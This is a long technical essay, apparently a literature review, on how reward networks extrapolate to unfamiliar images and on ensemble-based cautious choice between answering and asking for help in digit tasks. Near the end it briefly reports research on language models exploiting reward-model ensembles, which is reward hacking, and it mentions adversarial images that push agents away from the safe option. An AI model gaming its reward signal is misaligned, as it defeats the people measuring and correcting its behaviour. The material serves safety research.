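Many networks, including those in the digit task, are built from ReLU units, which take an input z and output max(0, z). Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a linear formula in each. Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing number t moves the image along a ray, a straight line from the origin. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them, and from then on every estimate changes at a constant rate as t grows.

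Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that a ReLU network's predictions can become almost linear soon after an input leaves the training data. They trained networks on simple mathematical functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions just outside the training range. The lines had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. They also proved that, for two-layer networks, the distance an input must move along a ray from the origin to bring the slope within ε of its final value is proportional to 1/ε. The proof makes the idealised assumption that the network is infinitely wide and training takes infinitely small steps.

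A ReLU network therefore cannot correctly extrapolate most curved functions. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions correctly when the training inputs covered every direction, but the error was much larger when one input dimension was constant throughout training. Digit images have this problem because their outermost pixels are nearly always black, whereas a coat can fill the frame.

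A classifier usually turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends on the differences between the outputs. If two outputs grow at different rates, the difference between them grows without limit. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the probability of one class approaches 1 along almost every ray, provided no two classes have identical slopes in the outer regions. They consider this condition very weak.

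For the digit task, this theory implies that far enough along almost any ray, the agent chooses a digit instead of asking for help. The ten digit estimates always add up to 1, so their slopes along a ray add up to 0. Unless every slope is exactly zero, at least one is positive, and that estimate will eventually pass 0.25, the value of asking for help. For example, if the estimate for "seven" is 0.15 and rises by 0.05 with each unit of distance, it passes 0.25 after two units.

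Hein and colleagues point out that setting a minimum confidence for answering won't catch these inputs, because the confidence is high. They show that a radial basis function network avoids the problem. In this kind of network, each stored example contributes an amount that falls off quickly with distance, much like the Gaussian kernel of the previous section but without dividing by the sum of the weights. Far from the data, all contributions vanish and the classes become equally likely. Their bound can be used to calculate how far an input must be from the data for the probabilities to be nearly equal. Suppose there are ten classes, the kernel is exp(−d²), and the contributions to any two classes differ by at most 10 in total. Every probability then lies between 9% and 11% once the nearest example is more than about 2.2 units away.

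Ordinary networks can be trained to be less confident on unfamiliar images. In one method, half of each training batch consisted of noise images, and a penalty discouraged confident predictions on them. A stronger version also searched near each noise image for the variant with the most confident prediction and penalised that prediction. The training lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated images, such as clothing and letters for networks trained on digits, with similar accuracy on the original task. A designer of a reward network could try training each action's estimate on noise images towards that action's average reward.

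*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) changes the network instead. It adds an extra class and proves that, in a ReLU network, this class dominates the original ones far from the data. An agent could treat the extra class as a signal to ask for help. But the designer would have to decide in advance what the safe response is, as with a distance cutoff.

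### The return to the average

Kang and colleagues observed that as images became less familiar, their networks' predictions moved towards a constant rather than becoming more confident. This constant was close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimises the training loss when the network has to ignore its input. For squared error, the optimal constant is the average reward of each action, which in the ten-class task is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. For a standard classifier, it is the share of each label in the training data. Abstaining is never the best action on a training image, so its share is zero, and a classifier that predicts this constant still never abstains.

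To test how general the pattern was, the researchers trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. The networks predicted class probabilities, rewards, or a mean and standard deviation. The researchers measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple model to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 means the model did no better than chance, and 1 means it told them apart perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution for all three types of output.

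The networks that predict a standard deviation predicted a larger one on unfamiliar images, as expected if they were returning to a constant that describes the whole spread of the training data. If unfamiliar images simply made all outputs smaller, a classifier would also become less confident, but the predicted standard deviation would fall.

Some of the measurements deserve caution. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set can get a high score just because it over-represents one kind of familiar image, on which the network would do well. In the text dataset of Amazon reviews, they kept only the novel reviews that the network had misclassified, to enlarge the difference from the training data. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone may have brought the predictions closer to the constant. Most of the evidence comes from the image datasets, which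 did not depend on such a selection.

Each layer of the network multiplies the previous layer's features by a table of weights and then adds a bias. To explain the network's predictions on unfamiliar images, Kang and colleagues propose that the trained weights respond strongly to only a few directions in the space of possible features. In their account, familiar images produce features largely in those directions, but the features of unfamiliar images lie partly outside them, so the layer passes on a weaker signal.

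Suppose a layer responds only to the first of two features. A familiar image with features (3, 1) gives a signal of 3, while an unfamiliar one with features (1, 3) gives a signal of 1, although both pairs have the same overall size. If three successive layers each cut the signal to a third, 1/27 of it remains, or about 4%. In the networks Kang and colleagues measured, the signal in the later layers weakened as they rotated digits or added noise to photographs, and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions the weights respond to.

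As the signal from the image fades, the biases determine the output. The researchers calculated a network's output with the signal at one of its last layers set to zero, and it closely matched the optimal constant solution. They found that the signal also weakened in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in many classes, and in networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale the features.

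They also proved parts of this for a simplified network. In deep ReLU networks without biases, training tends to produce weights that respond to roughly one direction in each layer, and images whose features lie outside that direction produce small outputs. If the network has a single bias at the end, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the boundary between the two classes. It approximates the optimal constant solution only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. The proofs cover classifiers with two classes, so the evidence for reward networks comes from the experiments.

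### Length and direction

"Far" from the data means different things in the two theories. In the results of Xu and Hein and their colleagues, an input moves away from the data as every pixel value is multiplied by a growing number t, which makes the vector of pixel values t times as long. Kang and colleagues rotated images, added noise to them or changed their style. A rotated digit has roughly the same amount of ink as an upright one, so its pixel vector has about the same length but points in a different direction.

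A single network can show both effects, as the simplified network with one final bias illustrates. Write its output as f(x) + b, where f is the part without biases. Because ReLU units leave positive numbers unchanged and set negative ones to zero, multiplying the input by a positive t just multiplies the signal:

f(tx) + b = t · f(x) + b

Suppose a reward network of this form has a bias of 0.1 for "seven" and adds a signal of 0.9 for a clear picture of a 7. A picture of a boot, which points in an unfamiliar direction, might produce a signal of only 0.09. The estimate for "seven" is then 0.19, and if the estimates for the other digits are lower, the agent asks for help. If the boot were ten times as bright, the signal would be 0.9 and the estimate would be 1, the same as for the clear 7.

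Pixel values, however, usually lie between 0 and 1, so an image that already contains a white pixel can't be scaled up any further. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images, although they could still construct images on which networks were confidently wrong. Kang and colleagues limit the length of the inputs in their proofs. Their account seems more relevant than Hein's to a picture of a boot, but a bright, full-frame picture may still produce a stronger signal than a thin pen stroke.

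*Exactness at Inference* (2026), a paper on when models generalise beyond their training data, compares the two accounts. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues trained small networks on the function x² between −3 and 3. A network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, predicted roughly 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 continued in straight lines on both sides of the training range, and the other returned to its bias on one side. They conclude that predictions diverge when a network has unbounded outputs, inputs with few dimensions and no normalisation layers. They expect predictions to return to a constant when the inputs have many dimensions, when normalisation keeps the features within bounds, or when a softmax limits the outputs.

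This division is useful, but the reward networks don't fit it neatly because their outputs are unbounded and their inputs have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Kang and colleagues still found that reward predictions returned to a constant, and that the signal weakened even without normalisation. The number of dimensions and the limited range of the pixels therefore seem to matter more than the form of the output. A softmax doesn't guarantee a return to a constant either. Hein and colleagues proved that an output can stay between 0 and 1 and still approach certainty.

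### Exceptions

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions did not return to the optimal constant solution. One involved adversarial images, which are altered on purpose to cause a mistake. They slightly changed the pixels of digit images in the directions that most increased the network's error. By their measure, the altered images were less familiar than the originals, yet the predictions were farther from the optimal constant solution and the signal was stronger in every layer. They suggest that the alteration pushes the features towards directions the weights respond to. If so, an adversary could make an agent pass over the safe option on the inputs where it is most needed.

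In the other case, which needs no adversary, the researchers trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces. When they blurred the photographs, the estimates moved towards the average age, as expected. When they added impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the image, the estimates rose away from the average. The researchers aren't sure why, but the network may have learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar image can therefore still contain a pattern that strongly affects the prediction, as the letter o does in the digit task.

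Kang and colleagues admit that they can't yet say when a network's predictions will return to a constant, or how far they will move toward it. How far they move matters a great deal for a safe option.

### How much signal leaves the safe option ahead

Neither group of researchers tested the following explanation of why their results differ, so it is a hypothesis. Assume that on an unfamiliar image every estimate moves in a straight line from the value it would have on a clear familiar image towards the action's average reward. Let s be the share of the signal that remains, from 1 on a familiar image to 0 when only the average is left. If μ is the average reward of a risky action and h its reward when right, the highest risky estimate is

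μ + s · (h − μ)

The safe option, with its constant reward c, has the highest estimate when this is below c, which happens when

s < (c − μ) / (h − μ)

In the digit task, c is 0.25, μ is 0.1 and h is 1, so the threshold is 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17. In the ten-class abstain task, c is 0, μ is −3.5 and h is 1, so the threshold is 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78. An agent in the digit task asks for help only after losing more than 83% of the signal, while an agent in the abstain task abstains after losing about 22%.

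| Share of signal remaining | Highest digit estimate (help gives 0.25) | Highest class estimate (abstaining gives 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.64 | −0.80 |
| 40% | 0.46 | −1.70 |
| 20% | 0.28 | −2.60 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −3.05 |

With 60%, 40% or 20% of the signal remaining, both networks' predictions have moved the same way towards their averages, but only the agent in the abstain task takes the safe option. An agent can therefore rarely ask for help on clothing even when its network's predictions have moved substantially back towards their average.

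The two tasks can be compared on one scale by multiplying every reward in the digit task by 5 and subtracting 4, which doesn't change which action is best. A right answer still gives 1, a wrong one gives −4, and asking for help gives −2.75. The abstain task has the same rewards for right and wrong answers, but abstaining gives 0. To match that, asking for help in the original digit task would have to give 0.8 instead of 0.25. The abstain task is therefore equivalent to a digit task with a much higher reward for the safe option. The number of classes makes little difference. With 17 or 26 classes, as in the two BREEDS collections, the threshold in the abstain task is still about 0.79.

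The straight-line assumption is crude, and it also supposes that the remaining signal points to a single digit. If a boot looked equally like a 7 and a 9, neither estimate could exceed 0.5, and the agent would ask for help once less than 37.5% of the signal remained. With a safe reward equivalent to 0.8, it would ask for help however much signal was left. Mixed signals therefore favor the safe option in both tasks, but more so in the task where the safe reward is already high.

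Researchers could test the hypothesis by recording the highest digit estimate on every clothing image and counting how many fall below a given safe reward. Because the estimate for help is a constant, they could change it from 0.25 to 0.8 in the existing networks without retraining. If the hypothesis is right, agents should ask for help on many more clothing images. If the networks don't return to the average on clothing at all, many of the highest estimates will be above 0.8, and agents will still rarely ask for help.

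Mohammedalamen and colleagues changed the safe reward to 0.1 and 0.5, for which the thresholds are 0 and 0.44. On unfamiliar images, their cautious agents asked for help less often at 0.1 and almost always at 0.5. These results agree with the direction of the prediction, but the agents combine the estimates of many networks, so the results do not establish what a single network does.

### Other possible reasons for the difference

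The experiments differ in the kind of unfamiliar image they use, as well as in the reward for the safe option. Most of the unfamiliar images that Kang and colleagues used still belonged to a class the network had learned. A noisy picture of an automobile still has a correct answer, and the agent abstains because it might miss it. When a network has learned only digits, no answer it can give for a picture of a boot is correct. The experiments on corrupted photographs don't establish that the signal fades at the same rate for images outside every class.

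The signal might not fade at all on images of clothing, which covers more of the frame with bright pixels than handwriting does. Some unfamiliar images, such as those with impulse noise, produce a stronger signal than familiar ones. If the signal stayed strong, the digit networks would choose digits because their reward estimates were high, and the size of the safe reward would matter much less.

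Differences in training could also contribute. Hein and colleagues note that weight decay by itself reduces overconfident predictions, and the digit networks were trained without it. Kang and colleagues used it for their own digit networks, which were otherwise similar in design. Weight decay can't be essential to the return to a constant, though, because their OfficeHome networks showed the same trend without it.

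### When the average favours a risky action

As with the prior means of the Gaussian process, a return to the average helps only if the safe option has the highest average. Kang and colleagues' design rule is to choose what the network predicts so that its optimal constant solution corresponds to the cautious action. Both reward tasks satisfy this rule, since 0.25 is above 0.1 and 0 is above −3.5. The threshold also depends on the size of the gap, so the agent won't choose an option that is only slightly better than the average until the signal is almost completely lost.

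The rule fails more easily than these tasks suggest. If 30% of the training digits had been 1s, the average reward for "one" would have been 0.3. A network whose predictions no longer depended on the image would fall back on the average rewards and choose "one" for every image of a boot.

Records from a competent decision-maker cause a more serious problem. Under bandit feedback, an action's average reward covers only the times someone took it. Suppose the person who made the record was right 95% of the time for every class they chose. In the abstain task, each class then has an average recorded reward of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75, compared with 0 for abstaining. A network fitted to this record would return to 0.75 for each class on unfamiliar images, so the agent would keep answering however little signal remained. The average of −3.5 holds only if the record covers every action on every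 image, or if someone tried the actions at random.

Rocha and colleagues argue that a prediction that returns to a constant can be more dangerous than one that reaches absurd values, because a plausible number arouses less suspicion. In the example of the competent decision-maker, an estimate of 0.75 for an unfamiliar image would look ordinary, even though it is how often that person was right about familiar images.

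## Using disagreement among reward models to choose cautiously

A single network's estimate for an action doesn't show whether another network trained on the same digits would give a similar one. Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore use the differences between their 2,000 digit networks as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Their agent looks for a way of acting that does reasonably well even if the less favourable estimates are correct. Its most cautious version asks for help on 89% of clothing images, whereas an agent that follows one network asks on fewer than 2%.

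### Where the networks agree

The method works only if the networks agree about the safe option and disagree about the others. Every network estimates a reward of about 0.25 for asking for help, so Mohammedalamen and colleagues expect a cautious agent to favour that option when it is uncertain about the other actions.

The networks' estimates for the digits differ because each network has to learn features that tell the ten digits apart, and networks with different starting weights learn different features. These features all work on digits, but they have never been tested against rewards for boots, so when shown a boot, one network may give its highest estimate to "seven" and another to "eight". A Gaussian process doesn't show this contrast between actions, because its variance is the same for every action.

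The contrast comes from the features that the networks learn. Young works out what happens in a linear model, which has fixed features, when it has more weights than training examples. If the starting weights are random with standard deviation α, the variance of the trained models' predictions on a new input x is

α² · ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that lies in directions no training input covers. The recorded rewards do not appear in the formula. An ensemble of such models would therefore disagree about asking for help as much as about "seven", and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. Doubling α would also double the spread of the predictions without any change in what the data show. Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than the agent's lack of knowledge. The digit networks are not linear, but the formula raises the question of how much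 of their disagreement depends on the choice of starting weights.

### How the agent reaches a decision

The agent settles on a policy, which here means a probability for each of the eleven actions on a given image. Write π(a) for the probability of action a and r̂ₙ(x,a) for the estimate from network n. The policy's value under that network is

Σₐ π(a) · r̂ₙ(x,a)

The agent starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats four steps 100 times:

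1. It draws N networks and calculates the policy's value under each.
2. It keeps the k networks with the lowest values and averages their reward estimates for each action.
3. It uses these averages to calculate each action's regret, which is the action's reward minus the policy's value.
4. It adds each regret to a running total for that action, then sets the new probabilities in proportion to the totals, counting negative totals as zero.

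Step 4 is a standard learning rule called regret matching. The notation "1-of-20" means N is 20 and k is 1, so the agent uses only the least favourable of 20 networks in each round. At that setting, 100 rounds go through all 2,000 networks once.

Suppose the first policy gives every action a probability of 1/11. In the first round, the least favourable network assigns a reward of 1 to "seven", 0 to the other digits and 0.25 to help. The policy's value is 1.25/11, or about 0.11, so the regrets are 0.89 for "seven", 0.14 for help and −0.11 for every other digit. The next policy chooses "seven" 87% of the time and help 13%. If the least favourable network in the second round favours "nine", this policy is worth 0.03. The total regrets are then 0.85 for "seven", 0.85 for "nine" and 0.35 for help, so the next policy chooses them with probabilities of about 41%, 41% and 17%.

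Whether help stays in the policy depends on how many different digits the networks rate highest. If these are only "seven" and "nine", an even mixture of the two is worth 0.5 under every network. Help then has negative regret and eventually disappears from the policy. If the networks rate many different digits highest, the total regret for help keeps growing.

### Conditional value at risk

Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, introduced the k-of-N method and related it to measures of financial risk. Two such measures use a ranking of all possible reward functions, from least to most favourable for a given policy. Conditional value at risk at the 5% level is the policy's average value over the least favourable 5%. Value at risk is its value at the 5% mark, so it doesn't depend on how bad the results below that mark are. *Policy Gradient Bayesian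 Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) objects that value at risk ignores rare but potentially catastrophic outcomes. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is also NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

The k-of-N method approximates conditional value at risk. Let η be a reward function's position in the ranking, from 0 for the least favourable to 1 for the most. A k-of-N policy gives that position the weight

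(N/k) · Pr(fewer than k of the other N − 1 draws are less favourable)

For k = 1 this equals N(1 − η)ᴺ⁻¹. The 1-of-20 setting therefore puts 64% of its weight on the least favourable 5% of reward functions, while conditional value at risk at the 5% level puts all of its weight on that 5%. The 1-of-20 setting puts 88% of its weight on the least favourable 10%. As N increases with k/N fixed, the cutoff becomes sharper and the two measures converge.

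Settings with the same ratio can behave differently. The 1-of-5 setting puts 67% of its weight on the least favourable fifth of cases, and 10-of-50 puts 89% there. Chen and Bowling compared them on a simplified diabetes task, in which a policy sets a patient's insulin dose three times a day without knowing exactly how the patient will respond. The 10-of-50 policy earned less reward than the 1-of-5 policy in favourable cases and slightly more in the least favourable fifth.

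Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe the method as a game in which an opponent sees the N draws and picks the k that are worst for the agent's policy. A policy that does best against this opponent is also best by the k-of-N measure. The agent can therefore use techniques developed for games with hidden information, and the paper proves a bound on how far the resulting policy can be from the best one.

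The bound is too loose to support the digit experiments. With eleven actions, rewards no larger than 1 and 100 rounds, it guarantees with 95% probability only that the best policy produced is within about 1.6 of the optimum, which is more than the entire reward range of 1. Bringing the bound below 0.1 would take about 27,000 rounds, or 540,000 networks if each were used only once. The bound also applies to the best policy in the sequence or to one picked at random, but the experiments used the last one. The training curves are better evidence that 100 rounds are enough, because they levelled off quickly and varied little between runs.

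### When asking for help wins

A simplified case shows how much disagreement the agent needs. Suppose k is 1 and there are m fixed networks, each of which gives 1 to a different digit, 0 to the other nine and 0.25 to help. A policy that always chooses "seven" is worth 0 under every network but one. Choosing among the m favoured digits with equal probability is worth 1/m under every network. No other mixture of digits guarantees more, because any mixture gives at least one favoured digit a probability of 1/m or less.

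Asking for help guarantees 0.25, so it beats the mixture, which is worth 1/m, only when m is greater than 4. With four favoured digits the two options tie, and with five the mixture is worth 0.2. A rule that scored each action by its own lowest estimate would ask for help at much lower levels of disagreement, because two networks with different favourites would bring every digit's score down to 0.

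The 1/m guarantee assumes that one of the networks is right. On a picture of a boot, they may all be wrong, and then choosing at random among three digits earns nothing. The agent accounts for uncertainty about which network is right, but not for the possibility that none of them is.

In this example, averaging the networks would lead to the same decision, since the average estimate for each favoured digit is also 1/m. The two methods can differ when the networks divide unevenly. Suppose 15 of 20 fixed networks favour "seven" and the other five each favour a different digit. The average for "seven" is 0.75, so an agent that uses averages answers "seven". An agent that considers only the worst case can guarantee itself only 1/6, because there are six favoured digits, so it asks for help.

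The real method draws new networks in each round, so a rare dissenting network matters less. The table assumes that every network still gives 1 to one digit and 0 to the rest, and that the networks that don't favour "seven" are split evenly among the other nine digits. The percentages follow from the binomial distribution.

| Setting | Share of networks that must favour "seven" for it to beat asking for help |
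|---|---|
| 1-of-20 | 93% |
| 1-of-10 | 87% |
| 5-of-10 | 60% |
| 10-of-10 | 25% |

In the 1-of-20 setting, the answer "seven" is worth 1 in a round only if all 20 networks drawn favour it. If p is the share of all networks that favour it, the chance that all 20 do is p²⁰, which exceeds 0.25 only when p is above 0.93. The 10-of-10 setting averages every network it draws and isn't cautious at all. A designer can therefore choose k and N to set how much agreement the agent needs before it answers.

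### Results on clothing, letters and digits

Mohammedalamen and colleagues judged the policies in two ways. In the first, the agent seeks a policy that does well on average over a collection of images, and ranks the networks by that average. In the second, it treats each image as a separate problem and ranks the networks again for each one. The table shows how often the 1-of-20 agent asked for help.

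| Images | Ranked over all images | Ranked for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | 6% | 68% |
| Familiar digits | 0.03% | 2.83% |

When the agent handled each image separately, it asked for help 46 times as often on clothing as the single-network agents did on average, and 69 times as often on letters. It asked less often at less cautious settings. Accuracy on familiar digits ranged from 96.9% to 99.4% across all settings. According to the article's main text, the agent asked for help on less than 2% of familiar digits even at the two most cautious settings, but the appendix gives 2.83% for 1-of-20.

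Caution lowered the average reward on familiar digits, where the rewards are known and the loss can be calculated. With each image handled separately, the cautious 1-of-20 agent was wrong on 0.30% of digits, compared with 0.59% for the 10-of-10 agent. It also gave 2.52 percentage points fewer right answers, so it lost almost nine right answers for every mistake it avoided. Its average reward was about 0.976, compared with 0.994. This loss is small, but it would be larger for an agent that often saw unclear digits.

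The two columns differ so much because differences between networks average out over many images. Suppose an agent has one answer for each clothing image, and each network estimates that answer's reward as 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently from image to image. On a single image, the lowest of 20 estimates is almost certainly 0, since the chance that all 20 are 1 is about one in a million. Over 10,000 images, every network's average is close to 0.5, and the lowest of the 20 averages is about 0.49. Asking for help earns 0.25, which is more than 0 but less than 0.49. Real networks' estimates are not independent from image to image, and some networks give low estimates to the policy's answers across clothing in general, which may be why the agent still asked for help on 29% of those images.

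The right ranking depends on what the agent must avoid. If only the total reward matters, an occasional bad answer does little harm and ranking the networks over all images makes sense. If a single bad decision could be serious, the agent should rank them separately for each image. Ranking over all images also requires having the whole collection in advance, which isn't possible when an agent meets novel inputs one at a time.

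The cautious agents asked for help less often when the reward for asking was 0.1, partly because asking then had little or no advantage over choosing each of the ten digits with equal probability, which is worth about 0.1 under every network. On familiar digits, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 0.00%, 2.83% and 7.63% of images as the reward rose from 0.1 to 0.25 and 0.5. Its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 96.9% and then 92.4%, although the commentary in the appendix describes accuracy as improving.

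### A task without a designated safe action

An agent could do well on the original task just by learning that action eleven always gives a reward of 0.25. Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore designed a task with only the actions for the ten digits. Action a, where a runs from 0 to 9, gives a reward of a + 1 if it matches the image and −(a + 2)/9 if it doesn't. Both the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one grow with the digit.

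| Action | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average over all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "zero" | 1 | −0.22 | −0.1 |
| "four" | 5 | −0.67 | −0.1 |
| "nine" | 10 | −1.22 | −0.1 |

The averages are equal by design. If the ten digits are equally common, each action is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is

(1/10)(a + 1) − (9/10)(a + 2)/9 = (a + 1 − a − 2)/10 = −0.1

A network whose predictions return to the average on unfamiliar images gives the agent no guidance here, because all ten estimates approach −0.1 and any small difference between them decides the choice. The actions differ only in how much their rewards vary, with a standard deviation of 0.37 for "zero" and 3.37 for "nine".

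Greedy selection tends to favour high digits. Suppose a network's reward estimates for an image of a boot correspond to a 30% chance that it is a 2 and a 20% chance that it is a 9. The reward estimate is 0.59 for "two" and 1.02 for "nine", so the agent answers "nine". This would be a good bet if those probabilities were accurate, but for a boot they come from extrapolation.

A cautious agent might have ten fixed networks that each favour a different digit, again with k = 1. Guessing uniformly is worth −0.6 under the least favourable network, and always answering "zero" is worth −0.22. The best policy is worth −0.1 under every network. It chooses "zero" 33% of the time, "one" 17%, and so on down to "nine" at 4%, so its average digit is 2.5, compared with 4.5 for a uniform guess. Caution in this task therefore shifts the agent's choices towards low digits, though the agent still chooses high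 ones occasionally.

The experiments showed such a shift. On clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 agents chose lower digits on average than the agents that weren't cautious, whichever way they ranked the networks. The differences were smaller on letters when the agents ranked networks over all images, but the order of the settings stayed the same. All the agents still labelled nearly all familiar digits correctly. A detector of unfamiliar images could not have produced this behaviour on its own, because the task has no help action for it to trigger. However, the designers did have to adjust the training by dividing the loss for action a by (a + 1)², which gave errors on high digits less weight.

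### Help that is only sometimes available

Another version of the task restores the help action and adds a signal showing whether help is available. If it is, asking for help gives a reward of 0.05, which is better than any wrong answer and worse than any right one. If it isn't, asking gives −11/9, the same as the worst wrong answer.

When the signal was on, the cautious agents of Mohammedalamen and colleagues asked for help on unfamiliar images much more often than the other agents did. When it was off, they never asked for help and chose lower digits instead. They learned this behavior from the rewards alone. However, the signal was familiar and kept its meaning on the new images. An agent that met an unfamiliar signal along with an unfamiliar image would have had less information to guide its choice.

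Caution was much more expensive on familiar digits in this version. With networks ranked for each image and help available, the 1-of-20 agent labelled 84.1% correctly, asked for help on 10.4% and answered the remaining 5.5% wrongly. With help unavailable, it was right on 88.5% and wrong on 11.5%. The 10-of-10 agent was wrong on about 0.7% in both cases. (The appendix also gives results for the single-network agents, but their accuracy figures match those from a different experiment to the second decimal place, so 10-of-10 is a safer comparison.)

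So the cautious agent made many more mistakes on digits it had been trained on, probably because the rewards penalize some mistakes less than others. The penalty is 0.22 for a wrong "zero" and 1.22 for a wrong "nine", so an agent that isn't quite sure of a 9 may choose a lower digit to limit its loss. The method should do this when it gives weight to the least favourable network, but a user who wanted the digits read correctly would not call it safe.

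### How much data caution requires

To see whether the agents learn caution from the data, Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the original help task with networks trained on 1%, 10% or 100% of the digits. Before training, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rewards, so that a single example would not be enough to show that the reward for help is constant.

With 1% of the data, or 600 images, a more cautious setting no longer made the agent ask for help more often. With 10%, it did, and the effect was stronger than with the full dataset. When the 1-of-20 agent ranked the networks for each image, it asked for help on about 30% of pictures of the letter a with 1% of the data, 90% with 10% and 80% with all of it.

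The researchers' explanation is that the networks had not seen enough data to infer that asking for help gives a small but consistent reward. But a lack of data may not have been the problem. The average of 600 noisy rewards is accurate to about 0.004, so an agent that assumed the reward for help was constant could have estimated it from these data. The networks made 10,000 passes through the 600 images, with the same noise each time, and could have memorised the noise. If so, they would predict that the reward for help varies from image to image, and would disagree about it on letters. Either way, the safe option loses its advantage when the networks are uncertain about it too.

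### Judging caution by eye

The experiments of Mohammedalamen and colleagues didn't define rewards for clothing and letters, so they can't show that asking for help was the better choice. The case for asking is still fairly convincing on clothing. If choosing a digit for a clothing image gave no reward, asking for help on 89% of these images would earn an average reward of 0.22 per image, compared with less than 0.01 for the single-network agents.

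The main text and appendix disagree about letters. The main text reports that when the 1-of-20 agent didn't ask for help, the letter resembled a digit, as o, s, i, l, j and z do. The appendix says the agents were more likely to ask for help on these letters, and interprets this as a sign that they recognised an ambiguous case. The action frequencies support the main text, except on j. With networks ranked for each image, the agent asked for help 0% of the time on an o, 10% on an s, 20% on an i, 30% on an l or a z, and 90% on a j, all to the nearest 10%. On most other letters it asked between 50% and 90% of the time.

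Nearly all the networks treat the letter o as a 0, so the agent sees no disagreement and answers "zero". That may be a sensible response to a round shape, but it would be a mistake if the agent's task were to read a serial number that mixed letters and digits, and the ensemble would give no warning.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Each of the 2,000 networks took about a minute and a half to train on a graphics processor, so each digit experiment took about 50 hours, even though the images are tiny. After training, the agent has to work out a new policy for each image, which at 1-of-20 means running all 2,000 networks. The researchers consider the lack of a network that could generalise the policy itself a critical limitation. They also don't compare their method with simpler uses of the same ensemble, such as subtracting a multiple of the spread from each average estimate, so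 it isn't clear how much of the caution requires the k-of-N procedure.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

The main objection to relying on disagreement is that the networks can all make the same mistake. Suppose "seven" has a true reward of 0 on some image, but a misleading pattern adds 0.6 to every network's estimate. Each network also has its own error, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of 20 estimates then averages about 0.41, so even the 1-of-20 agent chooses "seven" over asking for help. Adding networks would do little, since they would share the 0.6 error.

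An example comes from engineering, where networks can replace slow simulations of car crashes. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) tested ten networks that predict how a bumper beam deforms. Nine of them made almost the same predictions, with errors between 2.45% and 2.50% on unseen simulations. In two of the five test simulations, their predictions agreed to within a few millimetres but shared a bias. In one of these, the true value fell within two standard deviations of the ensemble's average only 5% of the time, compared with the roughly 95% expected if the errors were normal and the spread measured them correctly. The networks were accurate by most standards, but their agreement made them look much more reliable than they were.

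*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers similar engineering models, points out that ensemble disagreement doesn't explicitly compare an input with the training inputs. An ensemble detects an unfamiliar input only if its members happen to give different predictions for it, and designers have to check this by experiment. A nearest-neighbour distance does compare the input with the training inputs, but it doesn't indicate which action is safe.

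The problem gets worse when a system is optimised for high estimates. Developers train reward models to score answers, then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that using an ensemble of reward models reduced the language model's exploitation of their errors but did not eliminate it. In one summarisation task, all the reward models gave high scores to short responses, and ensembles brought only small improvements. According to the paper, training moves the answers away from the reward models' data and into areas where every member extrapolates wrongly in the same way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise links the dependence between members' errors to optimisation pressure, and notes earlier evidence that ensembles help most when their members already differ before the final stage of reward training. The digit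 networks all had the same architecture and dataset, so they shared any bias that came from either.

Larger reward models may disagree less even when their estimates are no more reliable. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proves that if each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble, the measured disagreement between members shrinks towards zero as the inner ensembles grow. Averaging cancels out differences between networks, so if each member averages 100 independent networks, the spread between members is a tenth of the spread between single networks. To the extent that a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, an agent that relies on disagreement could become less cautious when its designers replace small networks with large ones.

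Disagreement can still be useful. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations, cites evidence that models trained on the same data often disagree more where that data gives little support. It recommends treating disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty rather than a complete test for unusual inputs, and the results on clothing fit that description. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) offers a measure of the remaining risk, which is how often two members give the same wrong answer. On clothing, where every digit is wrong, this is how often two networks choose the same digit. Researchers could calculate this rate for the 2,000 digit networks without defining any new rewards, and it would show how often the agent's caution depends on a few dissenting networks.

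## A simulated driver that meets obstacles in a new place

In the digit tasks, each choice earns one reward and has no effect on what comes next. In driving, earlier choices matter, because a car that is already going too fast when an obstacle appears may not have time to slow down. Mohammedalamen and colleagues studied this in a driving gridworld, a simulation in which a car moves across a grid of cells. Obstacles appear only beside the road during training but on the road in the test, so the agent has to decide how fast to drive without having seen the reward for hitting one there.

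### The rules of the gridworld

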